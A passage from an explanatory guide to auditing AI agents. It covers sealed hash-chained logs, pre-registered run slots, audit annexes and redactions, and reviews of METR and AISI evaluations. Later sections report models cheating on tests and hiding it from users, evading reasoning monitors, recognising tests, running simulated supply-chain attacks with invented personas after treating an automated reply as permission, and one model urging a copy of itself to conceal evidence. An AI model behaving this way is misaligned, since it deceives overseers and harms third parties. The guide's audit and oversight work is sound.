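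The forger can also put 312 into record 3, which changes its fingerprint from 406 to 12. The chain is then consistent again. The forgery would succeed if the developer held the only copy, but it fails because the custodian has 406 on file. The forger would also need the private key to sign the new records.

The toy function is far too weak for real use. A payment of $523 in record 2 also gives 582, so a forger could write that amount without changing any fingerprint. SHA-256 is designed to prevent this.

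In Emirdag's version, the formula is

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time ‖ agent's identifier)

where ‖ means joining the items end to end. Since the formula uses the hash of the content instead of the content itself, the custodian can check the chain without reading anything confidential. A full check of a record has four steps. The checker recalculates the content hash, recalculates the chain hash, verifies the signature, and confirms that the record's number is one higher than the number before it.

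None of these steps detects the removal of records from the end of a chain, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. Sharif addresses this with a closing record that contains a hash of all the earlier hashes and, preferably, the number of records. The auditor should send that hash to the custodian as soon as testing ends.

### What a seal doesn't prove

A seal shows that nobody has changed a record since it was sealed, but the record may have been false from the start. If the harness logs "payment sent" when the bank rejected the payment, the chain will preserve the mistake. Emirdag accepts that the evidence doesn't establish whether a recorded action was correct or legal. The IETF slides for the Birkholz draft promise "cryptographic proof" that recorded behaviour equals actual behaviour, but a signature alone can't provide this.

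Agents may cover up evidence of misbehaviour, as METR warned in October 2026, so an agent shouldn't write the only record of what it did. Sharif accepts the agent's record alone at the lowest trust levels, but at higher levels recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. For the invoice agent, the fake bank can keep its own log of payments, and the auditor can compare it with the agent's record.

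Sharif also distinguishes records written before an action from those written after it. A log entry that a filter blocked a payment is much more convincing if the recorder wrote it before the payment could have gone through. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires a record before any money moves and expects another afterwards.

Omitted records are harder to detect than altered ones. Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbering will expose a suppressed record even if an attacker controls the recording software. This holds only if the record was numbered before it was suppressed. If the software drops an action before numbering it, the next action takes that number and no gap appears. Emirdag also concedes that if the developer and the custodian collude, they can invent or suppress records undetected by anyone who relies on the custodian's receipts.

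Sealing a run record doesn't correct flaws in the test. For example, if all 100 invoices were easy, the score is no more informative with a sealed record.

### Numbered slots

An auditor could also run extra tests and leave out some of the failures. Suppose the invoice agent succeeds in 92 of 110 runs, or 84%. If the auditor discards ten of the 18 failures and chains only the remaining 100 runs, the chain is still valid, but the score rises to 92%.

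Before the first run, the auditor seals a list of numbered slots, one for each planned run. Slot 37, for example, specifies a particular invoice, its supplier's records and the settings for the run. The auditor must record a result for every slot or explain why there is none. If a run is restarted, both attempts stay on the list. Anyone checking the audit can then spot an empty slot or a run that belongs to no slot.

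The list can't show whether an auditor secretly ran the whole test, disliked the result and then registered a slightly different plan. Billing records can help detect this. If the model's supplier charged for 210 sessions and the auditor reports 100, the other 110 need an explanation.

### An audit of AI discoveries

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines slots, sealed tests and saved records in its Discovery Certification Protocol. The protocol audits research agents, which run experiments and report results such as a faster program. It tests whether a similar agent could have achieved the same score without the experiments. That question isn't useful for an agent that pays invoices, but the protocol's record-keeping would suit most audits.

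Before the run, the auditor registers the model, the starting information, the budget, the scoring and stopping rules, and the statistical analysis. Each attempt has a preallocated slot, and every started attempt remains in the ledger, even if it crashes. The agents must commit their outputs before anyone reveals the final scores.

The result then has to pass through up to three gates:

1. The auditor scores the result on a sealed test, where it must beat a baseline by a margin fixed in advance.
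2. Fresh agents, called challengers, try to match the score. They get the same model and starting information, and any web pages the original agent saw, but none of its history and no new measurements. A single valid success refutes the claim.
3. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. One agent in each pair gets truthful feedback from its experiments, and the other gets neutral messages that contain no measurements. Truthful feedback must help by more than a set margin. A separate check compares two kinds of neutral message, which should make no difference.

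A result that passes the first two gates earns a grade called Core. The third gate is optional and leads to a second grade, called Evidence. If all n challengers fail, the auditor calculates an upper bound on their chance of success as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error, just as for the invoice agent's 300 clean runs. With 96 challengers and α = 0.01, the bound is 4.7%, just below the 5% limit that Ning and colleagues set. If each challenger had a 1% chance of success, all 96 would still fail about 38% of the time, so the test could miss a rare success.

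Each grade has four possible outcomes:

- **Pass:** the scores and the records meet the registered rules.
- **Refuted:** a challenger matched the result, or the claim clearly failed a condition.
- **Inconclusive:** the audit was incomplete, or the statistics left the answer uncertain.
- **Not evaluated:** the auditor skipped an optional grade, or an earlier outcome blocked it.

| Case | Original score | Score to match | Best challenger | Successes with truthful and neutral feedback | Core | Evidence |
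|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite with web access | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 30 of 30; 0 of 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Virtual catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 30 of 30; 0 of 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Yacht | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30; 0 of 30 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| Ionosphere | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30; 0 of 30 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| Device calibration | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.713 | Not run | Pass | Not evaluated |
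| Knapsack | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.936 | Not run | Refuted | Not evaluated |

In the SQLite case, the agent chose indexes for a database and cut the work needed to run a set of queries by 88.55%. In the catalyst case, it searched 32,768 simulated recipes. In the Yacht and Ionosphere cases, which use real datasets, the agent had to complete a table showing how well 16 data-processing methods performed. It knew two of the values, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six.

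No challenger succeeded in the five cases that passed Core. Device calibration used 80 challengers and the other four used 96. In the knapsack case, a packing puzzle, one challenger found two valid solutions that scored higher than the original. Ning and colleagues also ran a deliberately undersized audit with two challengers, which correctly came out Inconclusive.

The Core passes for Yacht and Ionosphere are less impressive than they look. The scored table included the eight measured values, which the challengers couldn't measure. Their failure shows that the measurements mattered, which isn't surprising. Even with truthful feedback, fresh agents matched the Yacht result in only 9 of 30 attempts, so the original run may have been lucky.

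In the Yacht audit's check on neutral messages, one agent changed a file it should have left alone, which made the audit incomplete. In the same check for Ionosphere, one differing pair among 60 was enough to leave the result uncertain. For both datasets, the benefit of truthful feedback also fell short of what the rules required. A test can be too small for any result to pass. The rules for the SQLite and catalyst cases required at least 28 of 30 pairs to favour truthful feedback, and with only 20 pairs even a perfect result would have failed.

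Because Ning and colleagues kept the original decisions, readers can see what changed afterwards. SQLite's Evidence grade was Inconclusive until they corrected a fault in the checking program and replayed the saved runs. In the Dry Bean case, challenger 78 created an extra file, so under the registered rules Core was Inconclusive and Evidence was not evaluated. The researchers later relaxed the rule, and both grades became Pass. They rightly report that result as exploratory, because they had already seen the challengers' scores when they changed the rule.

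Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves. They issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority to review and countersign the records, and every reported pass is marked "formal_certificate_issued=false". Cost is probably not the obstacle, since the 504 model sessions for the SQLite audit cost $61.13.

### What belongs in the annex

Run records show what happened in the tests but usually not who paid for them or how long the auditor had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for this context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. For each of its six features, the auditor should justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues then examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, to see what was missing.

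| Feature | What the annex should contain | What the 20 reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise and background | 12 described expertise, 3 background |
| What they evaluated | Version, parts covered, risks considered, and changes that would make the result obsolete | Most described the scope; none said when the result would become obsolete |
| How they did it | Method, and how to interpret the scores | All gave at least an overview |
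| Access and resources | Access to the system, computing, time and money | 7 specified them |
| Integrity | How the developer chose the auditor, payment, conflicts of interest and contract terms | 3 gave details |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 4 discussed peer review or quality checks; 5 offered a way to send corrections |

The integrity row is even worse than it looks, because the three reports that gave details mostly described arrangements with people hired for comparison with the AI, not with the auditors.

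Staufer and colleagues graded how fully each report described the work, not the work itself. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could earn full marks for review. Some auditors have since become more open. METR, for example, has disclosed its staff's social ties. Filling in the checklist takes time that a small auditor might prefer to spend on testing, but most of the answers are a sentence long, and a reader can't work them out from the scores.

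The missing obsolescence conditions are the easiest to fix. For the invoice agent, the auditor could write that the result no longer applies if the developer changes the model or lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details.

### Public and restricted material

According to the experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed, policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only at a high level. Other auditors read them to reproduce the work. One document will rarely suit both, and some of the evidence may be too sensitive to publish. The auditor can divide the material like this:

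| | Public summary | Public annex | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Customers and the press | Researchers and other auditors | Named reviewers, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Results | Main findings and their limits | Every score, with its calculation | Grades for individual runs that contain secrets |
| Tasks | What kinds of task the agent did | Examples, and the mix of tasks | All private tasks and answers |
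| Logs | Where the records are | Selected logs, and hashes of the rest | Full logs |
| Terms | Who paid, and who could edit the report | The full checklist | The contract, if it is confidential |

Each finding in the summary should cite its evidence, even when that evidence is in the restricted annex. The auditor should also publish a hash of the annex so that a reviewer who gets access later can confirm it's the same document the auditor relied on.

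The contract determines which redactions a developer can demand, but the auditor should declare all of them. The auditor should number each redaction and state its approximate length, the kind of information removed, who asked for it, and the auditor's view of its effect. An entry might read, "Redaction 3: two paragraphs on fraud filters, removed at the developer's request for security. Readers can't check finding 4 without them."

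In a run record, Emirdag would replace a redacted value with a receipt that contains a hash of the original, the redaction policy and the time. An authorised person who has the original can check that it matches. The hash hides a long document well but not a short value, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A laptop can do this in seconds for the million possible payments up to $10,000, counted in cents. To prevent this, the auditor should add a long random string to the value before hashing it and keep the string secret, but Emirdag's receipt has no field for this.

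Privacy law may also require deleting part of a record. Sharif replaces the deleted part with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so the next link can still be checked. An auditor should count the tombstones and ask about each one, because someone could use a privacy request as an excuse to delete an embarrassing run.

### Three ways to check a result

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
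|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the score | The grade for each run, and the formula | Wrong sums, dropped runs, misapplied rules | Wrong grades |
| Regrade the runs | Full logs, the environment's state and the grading instructions | Grading errors, cheating, bad exclusions | False logs, a faulty harness |
| Rerun the tests | The agent, harness, tasks and budget | Results that depended on luck or a faulty set-up | Faults in the tasks themselves |

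Recalculating takes little effort, and anyone with the data can do it. Ning and colleagues supply a program that repeats all their decisions offline from the saved records. This shows that the decisions follow from the records, but not that the records are accurate.

Regrading takes more work but can greatly change the score. In the earlier example of a grading program that passed half the bad payments, recalculation would again give 92 successes out of 100, while careful regrading would give 84.

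An exact rerun is often impossible. For the Yacht and Ionosphere audits, the commands didn't set a random seed and the model's supplier didn't identify the checkpoint, so a second researcher might test a different checkpoint. Fixing the seed may not be enough, because a server can do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order when it's busy. Web pages change, suppliers retire old models, and a developer who once provided a version without safeguards may refuse to do so again.

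A rerun should therefore aim for a compatible result rather than an identical one. If the invoice agent scores 92 out of 100 and another auditor tests it on 100 new invoices of the same kind, chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere from about 85 to 99. A score of 70 would need an explanation, which the auditors should look for in the two sets of logs.

### A one-page annex

All the details in this annex to an audit of the invoice agent are invented.

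| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | "Completes at least 90% of supplier payments correctly" |
| Agent | Version 2.1, with the harness and filters sold to customers; the model's supplier doesn't identify the checkpoint |
| Auditors | Two testers and a bookkeeper; neither tester had audited a payment agent before |
| Independence | The developer chose the firm and paid a fixed $50,000; no other business between them |
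| Access | Three weeks; agent's interface, logs and tool list; no access to model weights |
| Tasks | 80 ordinary and 20 unusual invoices, with a fake bank and fake suppliers |
| Limits per run | 10 minutes; 200,000 tokens; no outside network |
| Runs | 100 slots registered before testing; 103 runs started; three restarts after the auditor's server crashed (slots 17, 58 and 83); all logs kept |
| Score | 92 of 100 (95% interval: 85% to 96%) |
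| By type | Ordinary: 78 of 80 (91% to 99%). Unusual: 14 of 20 (48% to 85%) |
| Failures | Five wrong amounts, two duplicate payments, one wrong supplier; the agent reported success in six of the eight |
| Grading | By program; the bookkeeper rechecked all 8 failures and 30 randomly chosen passes, and found no errors |
| Seeds | The supplier doesn't offer them; an exact rerun is impossible |
| Seal | SHA-256 chain, signed by the auditor and time-stamped daily; a records firm holds the hashes |
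| Redactions | One: the names of two fraud filters, at the developer's request; no effect on the score |
| Restricted annex | Private invoices and full logs; qualified reviewers can apply to the auditor |
| Not tested | Deliberate fraud, invoices in languages other than English, and changes to bank details |
| Expires | After any change to the model, harness, tools or filters, or after six months |
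| Review | A second firm recalculated the scores but didn't regrade the runs |
| Corrections | The auditor publishes a contact address and a dated list of changes |

The grading entry leaves some doubt about the score. If eight of the 92 passes had been wrong, the bookkeeper's 30 checks would have missed all of them less than 4% of the time. With seven wrong, the chance rises to nearly 6%, so at 95% confidence the checks can't rule out seven bad passes. The agent's true record on these invoices could be as low as 85 out of 100, below the 90% the developer claimed.

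## From a score to a judgement

That annex reports the score, its margin of error and the gaps in the testing, but somebody still has to decide what follows from them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, produced no usable score, yet METR still reached a firm conclusion about what the model could not do.

### Three estimates from one set of runs

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. METR meant to measure the model's time horizon, but the model's cheating interfered with the measurement. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Sometimes the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the task's secret tests contained. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than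 in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

Each way of treating those runs assumes something different about what the model could have done honestly, and so gives a different estimate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | What it assumes about an honest attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | It would have failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
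| Leave out | It would have gone like the model's other runs on tasks of that length | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | It would have succeeded | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Any of these assumptions could be wrong. A model that cheats on a task may have been unable to do it honestly, or may have found cheating quicker. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving out the runs where it cheated overstates its ability. All three estimates also count any cheating that METR missed as honest success.

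The same problem can arise in a much simpler audit. Suppose that in 12 of the invoice agent's 92 successful runs, the agent opened an answer file that the auditor had left in the test folder by mistake. Its score is 80% if the auditor counts those runs as failures, 92% if the auditor counts them as successes, and 91% (80 out of 88) if the auditor drops them. The developer's claim of at least 90% holds under two of these three methods. The auditor can fix the problem here by deleting the file and rerunning the 12 invoices. This remedy is less dependable for long software tasks, where each rerun is expensive and the model may find another bug.

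A cheating rate also depends partly on the test. METR believes the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports AISI tests whose results point in the opposite direction from METR's. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. An auditor who reports that a model "cheats more" therefore needs to specify on which tests.

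### What METR concluded

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. It reached both judgements because other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities persuaded it that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

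The argument also depends on a premise METR left unstated, which is that state-of-the-art models could not fully automate AI research either. This was reasonable in June 2026, and OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol support it. In one test, the model had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours to days to fix these bugs, and the model solved only some of them. In another test, the model had five hours to improve a small language model through further training. It did better than GPT-5.5 but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies.

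The benchmark scores are the evidence most open to doubt, because OpenAI supplied them and had a model to sell. Undetected cheating would not necessarily undermine METR's conclusion, since it would normally make the model look more capable than it was. Weak elicitation is a greater worry. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting or a different harness might reveal more capability. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Apollo Research tested for this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop.

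The trend gives weaker support. It describes a typical new model, so it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol is exceptional, which was the possibility the 270-hour figure raised. METR had used the trend before alongside a measurement, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it had to use the trend in place of one. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and could check that this lay on the trend. It had also found no changes to that model's architecture or training incentives that were critical to the risk.

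METR's conclusion still holds up even though the measurement was rough, mainly because the result was so far from the threshold. Even a time horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would apply only to software tasks that somebody else had specified. Fully automated research also requires deciding which questions to study and noticing when a result is wrong.

The argument from the trend couldn't have settled a closer case. OpenAI's framework also has a lower threshold for self-improvement, called High, and OpenAI decided that GPT-5.6 Sol was below that too. METR's published judgement covers only Critical, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's decision about High. The argument will also stop working at some point, because a model that is merely on trend will eventually be dangerous. In November Kinniment and colleagues wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly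 and getting harder to measure.

Many people will know METR's work only from OpenAI's summary in the system card. OpenAI reports there that METR did not consider its result robust, but gives none of the three estimates. It also attributes METR's judgement to "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI", whereas METR cited benchmark scores and the trend. The difference is small, but a customer who wants to know why an auditor reached its conclusion should read the auditor's own text.

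### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve METR's views on risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.

There is some reason to believe this. The post that OpenAI approved describes a record cheating rate and the model's attempts to conceal its misbehaviour, which a company that wanted to censor it would have cut. METR has also been open about earlier cuts. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from a previous report on an OpenAI model, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He, too, wrote that the cuts had not affected the conclusions or tone.

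But METR adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's main judgement depended partly on scores that OpenAI had shared, so OpenAI could apparently have blocked publication if those scores had led METR to the opposite conclusion. An informal understanding is most likely to fail in that case. A favourable judgement reached on these terms is therefore weaker evidence than the same judgement from an auditor free to publish an unfavourable one, even if the terms did not change what METR wrote.

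METR itself draws a similar conclusion. It warns people not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that they can rely on METR to provide, and defends it as a trial of how third-party evaluation might work.

### Misbehaviour that is easy to see

METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it thought limited ability was the main thing preventing current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It also noticed the model's bad behaviour, but argued that this was reassuring in one respect.

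The argument is that the model cheated and concealed things fairly overtly, and that OpenAI detected this and told METR. OpenAI had also avoided training the model against its chain of thought, so the model had less pressure to hide its intentions there. If OpenAI's methods caught these tendencies, they would probably also catch worse ones, such as the model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims.

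The last step is doubtful. Suppose a monitoring system catches 95% of careless misbehaviour but only 20% of careful concealment. OpenAI would have a long list of careless incidents, and the list would look much the same if the system caught 90% of careful concealment. To find out how often the system catches careful concealment, someone has to stage it and count how many cases the system catches.

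OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the rate of grade 3 behaviour at about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' work. Grade 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had never seen it from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitor had given that grade only in OpenAI's synthetic tests of whether it worked. So the monitor can detect at least some staged plans, though a capable model might hide a real one better.

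METR raised the strongest objection to its own argument when it wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not determine whether models were behaving better or just hiding their misbehavior better, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

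### How often the model mentions being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. The most obvious check is to count how often the model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated. In alignment tests, Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

Transformer thought this complicated METR's reassurance. The model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them just as often without saying so, and the count would be the same in either case. OpenAI's system card contains the same caveat. If the model had stopped mentioning something it noticed, its other misbehaviour might be less overt than METR supposed.

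Other measurements don't agree about the direction of the change, or even the size of the problem.

| Who measured | What they counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Mentions of being in an alignment test | 16% of samples | 43% for one checkpoint |
| AISI, unprompted sabotage test | Signs that the model knew it was being evaluated | 3.2% | Not given |
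| AISI, test that starts after sabotage has begun | Signs that the model knew it was being evaluated | 9% | Not given |
| OpenAI | Reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring | Varies widely by test | Slightly higher at the same reasoning effort |

OpenAI's measure is broader, since a model can reason about how a program will grade its code without suspecting that anyone is testing its character. That may explain why OpenAI's result rose while Apollo's fell. Apollo also found that in about 70% of samples in one test, the model was completely wrong about what the test was for. A model that guesses wrongly can still spoil a test by behaving well for an irrelevant reason, or badly because it thinks nothing is at stake.

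A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, so it also helps to consider recognition and mentions separately. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both models' propensity to distinguish tests from real use and their ability to do so. A fall in unprompted mentions is much more reassuring if the model also does badly when asked directly to tell a test from a real task.

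AISI's results suggest that "overt" only partly describes GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to get past the checks it expected. It called this cheating in its reasoning, but often played it down or left it out in its messages to the user. METR's argument can therefore reassure only those who can read the raw reasoning, as METR and OpenAI could. A customer who sees only the final message has much less protection.

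The argument also doesn't carry over to the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Forkast reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of what it should have, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor. This is close to what METR warned about in June. Fewer flags are therefore weaker evidence of better behaviour than they used to be, though the result doesn't prove that Astra hides anything of its own accord, because the testers had told it to.

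### Reviewing the developer's argument

METR judged the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic shared the unredacted text with METR. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought that several of the claims supporting this conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments.

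METR disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment tests, fearing the model might have recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating both awareness of testing and hidden reasoning more deeply.

An auditor can agree with a conclusion while finding fault with the argument for it, as long as the auditor has other grounds. METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and it admitted that it would have been less confident otherwise. An auditor who has to report before release has no such record to rely on. A few weeks without a major incident are also limited evidence. They are good evidence against crude, frequent harm, but they show little about sabotage that is rare or takes months to have an effect.

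Unlike this review, METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research found the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate, though both reviews covered the same model. Someone who knows only that METR "reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of Opus 4.6" would not know what either review concluded.

A review of an argument can cover things that no test of the model would reach, such as how the company monitors its agents. But the review starts from the developer's account. METR can find a flaw in an argument Anthropic wrote down, but a danger Anthropic never thought of may not appear in the document. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and recommends its review of the earlier one because that covers the text as METR first received it. Other auditors would do well to publish their reviews of the first draft they receive, because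 if they publish only their opinion of the final draft, nobody outside can see which faults the developer fixed along the way.

### Testing two claims about Opus 5.5

For Claude Opus 5.5, METR again tested the model itself, but began with two written claims: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated the company's research during the model's development. METR's five tasks included a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to reason about.

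Such tasks bear more directly on the first claim than on the second. If the finished model is poor at research, the earlier models that Anthropic used while building it probably didn't speed up the work much. But an excellent finished model doesn't show that its predecessors were excellent, or that Anthropic's staff used them well. To judge what happened inside the company, an auditor also needs the company's records.

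METR called the evaluation preliminary, but the result is still easier to use than a bare score because METR wrote the claims down first. Readers can see what METR was trying to find out, and can object that a claim is too vague. They could object to "dramatically", for example, because two people could agree on how much faster research had become and disagree about whether it was dramatic.

METR also had more control over the wording than it had with OpenAI, because it had the final say after Anthropic's edits. It could therefore have withheld its name from a text it disagreed with, although Anthropic would still have decided whether to publish the excerpt in its system card.

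### A rate measured with the safeguards off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried a supply chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack involves planting malicious code in software that other people will use.

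Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the steps the model took in a simulation without internet access. The model had a summary of earlier failed attempts at its assigned task. It proposed attacking a target outside the test, found a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It then invented several people and had some of them submit harmless improvements and supportive comments, which persuaded a reviewer to accept the code.

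The comparison between the models is the most useful part of the result, because AISI tested them in the same way. Its strength depends on the number of runs. If there were 48 for each model, for example, the rates would correspond to 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95% intervals of 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large. But a model that attacked in 6% of runs would have about a one in 20 chance of making no attacks in 48 runs, so the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would not clearly show that it attacks less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

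The 29.2% is how often the model attacked in a situation that invited misconduct, with the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity switched off by AISI. Most customers will never put the model in such a situation, so the figure is not the released product's attack rate. To estimate harm from the product, an auditor would also have to know how often such situations arise and how often the safeguards miss an attack, neither of which AISI measured.

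Suppose customers give the agent ten million tasks a month, and one in 10,000 resembles AISI's test. That makes 1,000 risky tasks and, at AISI's rate, 292 attacks. Safeguards that stop 95% of the attacks would let about 15 through, while safeguards that stop 60% would let through about 117. The quality of the safeguards alone therefore changes the number of attacks that get through by a factor of eight. Every number here except AISI's rate is invented.

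AISI's own rate might also differ from the rate in real use. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was fake. The error could go either way, as a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual or might attack more freely because no real person could be hurt. After reading the transcripts, AISI judged it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

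Some of Astra's conduct is hard to classify. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Because the ambiguous reply could be to blame, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

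OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its simulation of ordinary coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often in everyday work and more often when an attack would help it finish a difficult security task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card included them. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to refuse more when a user seems to pose a high risk. This is a sensible precaution against hostile customers, but it wouldn't obviously help when an ordinary customer's agent oversteps on its own.

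Even a perfect score needs to be interpreted with the same care. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's reservations: the models' safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so price would not deter many attackers.

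Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He also said it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. This is a good example of a judgement that goes no further than the test, because it doesn't assume that an organisation's own network would fare like the simulated one.

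### Who decides on the release

None of these auditors decided whether a model went on sale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company then judged the safeguards sufficient for general release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had AISI's findings in time to describe them in its system card, and released the model with its classifiers on.

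OpenAI has also decided against releasing a model. In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So a developer's own testing can stop a release even when customers are waiting, though the same company could later decide that a successor was good enough.

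GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Under OpenAI's framework, meeting the threshold led the company to add safeguards, which it called its strongest yet, rather than withhold the model.

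An auditor given the same facts might have preferred to wait, but it would have been answering a different question, because a developer deciding on a release also weighs the product's benefits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better spreadsheets, stronger results in science and lower prices, none of which a safety auditor measures. Those benefits are real, but OpenAI also has an interest in finding that they outweigh the risks.

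A commissioner can limit the influence of that interest by having the developer write down, before testing starts, which findings would delay the launch. For the invoice agent, the list might include any payment to an account that isn't on the invoice, and any run in which the agent reports a failed payment as complete. The second rule would delay the launch, because the agent reported success in six of its eight failed runs. The developer could still launch anyway, but it would have to explain why to the auditor and, if the contract allows publication, to its customers.

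## What the report certifies, and why many auditors give no pass-fail stamp

A developer that goes ahead with a launch will probably want to tell customers about the audit. For the invoice agent, the auditor could sign this statement:

"Between 2 and 20 November 2026 we gave version 2.1 of the agent 100 test invoices, with the harness and filters that customers receive. It completed 92 payments correctly."

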